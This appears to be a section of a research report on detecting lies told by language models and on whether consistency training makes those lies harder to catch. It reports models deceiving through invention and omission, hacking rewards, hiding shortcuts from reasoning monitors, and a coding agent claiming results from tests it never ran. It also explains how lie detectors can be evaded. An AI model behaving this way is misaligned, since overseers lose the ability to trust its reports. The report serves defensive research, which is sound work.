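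Longer interactions may reveal deception that single-question tests miss. *LH-DECEPTION* simulates an AI agent that carries out a series of tasks for a supervisor, and a separate auditor reviews the full record. Across 11 leading models, deception increased when events put the agent under more pressure. The auditor also found "chains of deception" that a single-question test would not detect. This suggests that some models carry a deception forward without being instructed to, though it doesn't show whether the chains contained contradictions.

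A contradiction test can't detect some spontaneous deception, because the model misleads by leaving out a fact. Such an answer isn't a lie by the definition used here, and it breaks no constraint until the overseer asks about that fact directly. Luikham gave Llama a reason to invent something in some scenarios and a reason to leave something out in others. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI judge's scores averaged 6 for invention in the first group and 50 for omission in the second. The judge was sometimes too strict about omissions, but the difference is large.

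### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

A lying model's answers might reveal the lie even if they never contradict each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector in which the overseer asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after it makes a statement. None of the questions are about the statement itself. Some are about lying in general, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", some are about plain facts, and some have no clear answer, such as "Please pick randomly between yes and no." The overseer asks each question in a fresh copy of the conversation. A simple statistical formula, fitted to 1,792 examples of lies and true answers, then uses the model's answers to the 48 questions to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie.

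The researchers fitted the detector to lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, then tested it unchanged on other kinds.

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instructed, with new wordings of the instruction | 0.99 |
| Instructed, on one topic only | 0.98 |
| Trained, four versions of GPT-3 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Told to achieve a goal, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Sycophantic | 0.42 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the detector failed on sycophantic lies. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised its AUROC on these lies to 0.74.

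The detector seems to detect a tendency to go on lying. Its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It gave low scores when the researchers attributed false answers to an honest model, so it wasn't just recognising falsehoods. It also missed lies when the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on.

Asking unrelated questions is therefore a useful complement to searching for contradictions. A model that lies once and then answers truthfully will tend to contradict itself, but the unrelated questions may miss the lie. A model that keeps lying may avoid contradictions but show its tendency to lie in its answers to the unrelated questions. If consistency training made lies more coherent, the unrelated questions would matter more.

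Consistency training could weaken that test too. Methods such as BCT teach a model to give the same answer whatever irrelevant text comes before the question, and an earlier lie about software tests is irrelevant to whether Venezuela is in Asia. Such questions reveal less the more narrowly a model confines its lies. In the scenarios where GPT-3.5 lied to achieve a goal, a detector that used only the factual questions scored 0.53, close to chance. One that used only the questions with no clear answer scored 0.62, or 0.81 with probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know why those questions work, so it is hard to predict whether they would still work on a model trained to ignore irrelevant context.

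## Reducing honest contradictions while keeping lies visible

Some ways of reducing a model's honest contradictions put less pressure on its lies to be consistent. These include repairing answers outside the model, training towards answers that someone has verified, keeping some kinds of constraint out of training, and rewarding only final answers. Researchers have tried something close to each, but mostly on honest errors or sycophancy, and they didn't measure the detection gap in any of those experiments.

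### Repair outside the model

Because a constraint solver doesn't change the model, it can't teach the model to tell more coherent lies. If users see the repaired answers and the lie detector gets the raw ones, the detection gap stays the same. This protection follows from how the method works. The solver experiments didn't test it, because they included no deliberate lies. The drawback is that the solver must run on every batch of questions.

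An overseer can reduce the noise without training by asking each question several times in separate conversations and taking the most common answer. Suppose an honest model gets each yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, at random, and a constraint is violated when exactly one of two answers is wrong. Single answers would violate 18% of the constraints. With a majority vote over five answers, the error rate per question falls to 0.9% and the violation rate to 1.7%. The vote doesn't remove a lie that the model tells every time, so the lie still contradicts the model's truthful answers.

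This takes five times as many questions and works only on random errors, not on persistent ones like those Potash found in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The vote can also hide disagreement between separate copies of a model that invent different details, which is a sign of lying, so the overseer should keep the individual answers too.

### Verified answers as anchors

A developer can avoid rewarding false answers that agree with each other by verifying some answers and training the rest to agree with those. For the coding agent that never ran its tests, the developer would read the machine's log and mark "a results file exists" as false before rewarding consistency. The agent could then no longer earn the full reward by claiming that the file exists.

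The main drawback is that the developer has to check answers. If a lie earns the agent 1 point but needs ten false answers to support it, and the agent loses 0.2 points for each one the developer finds, the agent gains by lying unless the developer checks at least half of them. Raising the penalty to 2 points lowers that share to 5%. But a large penalty also falls on honest mistakes, and could teach the agent to answer "unknown". If the agent can tell which answers the developer can check, it could also lie only in the others.

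Calanzone and colleagues held known facts fixed in this way, and Akyürek and colleagues used trusted starting statements, but both were correcting honest errors. Africa and Mani tried something similar on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had deliberately trained to hack rewards, replacing a quarter or half of its consistency labels with labels from another model. Labels from the ordinary instruction-tuned 8B model reduced reward hacking further. Labels from the stronger 70B model made the reduction smaller, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better anchor. The experiment covered only one model with one fault, and nobody had verified the replacement labels.

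### Training with a lie detector

Checking answers during training may teach the model what the check misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this risk with a lie detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

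The detector was a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations at the end of a response. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels. They then simulated human raters who like a deceptive response unless they notice the deception. The raters gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, a rater had a 73% chance of preferring an undetected lie to a truthful response. The chance for a detected lie was 12%, according to the paper's formula and *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, although the paper's text gives 5%.

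If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. Lying therefore earns less than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies, if the model can't predict which lies will be missed. A model that can predict this still has an incentive to lie, because it earns 2 points for each lie that the detector misses.

Three conditions favoured honesty:

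- **A sensitive detector.** When the detector caught 95% of lies during labelling, the trained model lied in only 8% of its responses, even though it could explore by writing its own responses during training.
- **Off-policy training.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of paired responses, which gives the model less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the DPO model lied in 15% of its responses.
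- **Strong regularisation.** A penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, helped when the detector was weaker. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought the lying rate down to about 25%.

Under less favourable conditions, training could instead produce models that mostly told lies the detector missed.

These results come from small Llama models that already had honesty training, and from simulated raters. The dataset doesn't measure how useful a response is, so any loss of usefulness from the extra honesty is unknown. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to improve as models grow, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

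#### What carries over to contradictions

The detector read internal activations, and the experiment involved no consistency training, so its results apply to contradiction checks only by analogy. A contradiction check would first have to become sensitive enough. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful responses. With a detection gap of 0.135, an overseer relying on contradictions would need about 375 independent checks per statement to guarantee the same performance by Hoeffding's inequality, and few lies have that many independent consequences.

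There is also evidence against off-policy training. Han and colleagues found that a model kept more of its abilities when it wrote its own responses during consistency training than when it was fine-tuned on fixed responses. A developer who trains off-policy to give the model less room to explore may therefore lose some of the model's abilities.

Regularisation keeps the model close to the original, which helps only if the original is honest, and it may also preserve honest errors that the developer wants to remove. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, because developers now train reasoning models with ever weaker penalties. Regularisation may also fail to keep written reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat on tasks while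 their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. In the same study, models trained without the penalty showed more misalignment, so removing it isn't clearly safer.

### Constraints kept out of training

A developer can also leave some types of constraint out of training and use them for later checks. Suppose the coding agent's training covers files and test counts but not durations. The agent might invent a results file and consistently report that 212 tests passed. If it also says the tests ran one after another, at about two seconds each, the run should have taken about seven minutes, so a reported run time of 40 seconds would expose the lie.

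Reserving some types of constraint from training protects against a model that learns to satisfy only particular checks. Learning can be that narrow, as with Calanzone and colleagues' model, which satisfied nearly all implications but almost no negation rules. Their result also suggests that honest answers can still often violate a reserved type of constraint, which makes lies harder to detect. The overseer therefore has to measure the honest violation rate on the reserved constraints again after training.

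Better generalisation would lower that rate, but it could also help the model tell lies that satisfy the reserved constraints. Reserved checks can detect this but can't prevent it, and they lose their value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes them.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a similar precaution for lie detectors, keeping an additional monitor that is not used for labelling. They also found that a stricter threshold on the original detector could catch some of the lies it had missed, but with more false alarms. No one has tested whether reserved constraints would catch lies after consistency training.

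### Rewards on outcomes

Rewarding only the final answer also preserves the model's written reasoning as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for mentioning shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

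*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was improving while it got worse.

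The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. Contradictions could disappear in a similar way, because they too are only a visible sign of a fault.

Rate matching avoids direct pressure on the reasoning by scoring only how often a model chooses the suggested answer. Imran and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy from it. On questions without a cue, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 13% before training to 18% after, and gpt-oss-20b's went from 11% to 10%, both within the margin of error. The rate on questions without a cue could drift during training on other tasks, so they propose an extra, untested reward to hold it at its original value.

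Developers have also used outcome rewards in training against scheming. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes reinforcement learning that scored a model's actions but not its reasoning. The speaker acknowledges that an earlier fine-tuning stage put some pressure on the reasoning.

A reward that depends only on a model's output can still change its reasoning. Imran and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained to give safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. This may happen because such reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

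An outcome reward also does not protect contradictions if it scores agreement between answers, so a developer who wants to keep lies visible needs verified answers as well.

### A test of the detection gap

To measure directly how consistency training affects lies, researchers would need models that lie under known conditions about facts the researchers control. For example, they could put a machine log in the prompt and train a model to misreport the log when the prompt offers a reward for doing so, and to report it truthfully otherwise. To confirm that the model is lying, they could change the log and see whether the false answer changes to contradict the new version, as Hofstätter and colleagues did with passages about fruit.

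They would then train copies of each model in different ways:

- One copy gets consistency training on prompts that give it no reason to lie.
- Another gets the same training on a mixture of prompts with and without a reason to lie.
- Each has a matching control that trains on the same number of its own answers to the same prompts, with similar lengths but no selection, filtering or reward for agreement.

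The controls matter because training on a model's own answers can change its behaviour without any consistency objective, as Africa and Mani found.

The researchers would measure the honest violation rate e₀ and the lying violation rate e₁ before and after training, on both the constraints used in training and those held out. They would compare answers within one conversation, between copies that have the same reason to lie, and with answers given when the model gains nothing by lying. At every stage, they would also report accuracy, the share of lies, and the share of "unknown" or unusable answers, because a model that stops answering breaks no constraints.

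A fall in e₁ doesn't by itself show that lies have become more coherent, since a lying model makes honest errors too. If honest errors and lies break constraints independently, the share that lying breaks among those that honest errors leave intact is

x = (e₁ − e₀) / (1 − e₀)

Here are some invented results for constraints within one conversation.

| Model | Honest rate e₀ | Lying rate e₁ | Gap | Share broken by lying, x |
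|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.165 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.16 |
| Control | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Consistency training, result A | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Consistency training, result B | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.07 |

In result A, the lying rate falls only because there are fewer honest errors, and x doesn't change. In result B, the lies themselves cause fewer contradictions. Even result A would help the overseer only modestly, lowering the checks needed from 506 to 410. The number would fall much further if the lying rate stayed at 0.30, but that would require lies to cause more contradictions than before.

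The results would support different conclusions, depending on how the consistency-trained copies differ from their controls:

| Difference from the control | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| e₀ falls and x stays the same in all three comparisons | Training removed only honest errors |
| x falls within a conversation but not between copies | Lies became more coherent, but copies still invent different details |
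| x falls within conversations and between copies, but lies still conflict with answers given when lying doesn't pay | The model learned a separate false account |
| The model lies less often and its accuracy holds | Training removed some of the lies |
| Violation rates fall, but accuracy falls or "unknown" answers increase | The model may have lost ability, so the result says little about lies |

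If x falls on the trained constraints but not on the reserved ones, reserved checks would still be useful. If it falls on both, the model has learned a more general way to keep its lies consistent. If x falls only in the copies trained on prompts with a reason to lie, that would suggest developers should keep such prompts out of consistency training or verify the answers to them.

The test doesn't need to be very large. To distinguish result B from the control with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 720 independent checks for each rate. If they ran ten checks per topic, with a correlation of 0.1 between checks on the same topic, they would need about 1,400 checks on 140 topics. They would also have to repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because Africa and Mani's results varied widely from run to run.
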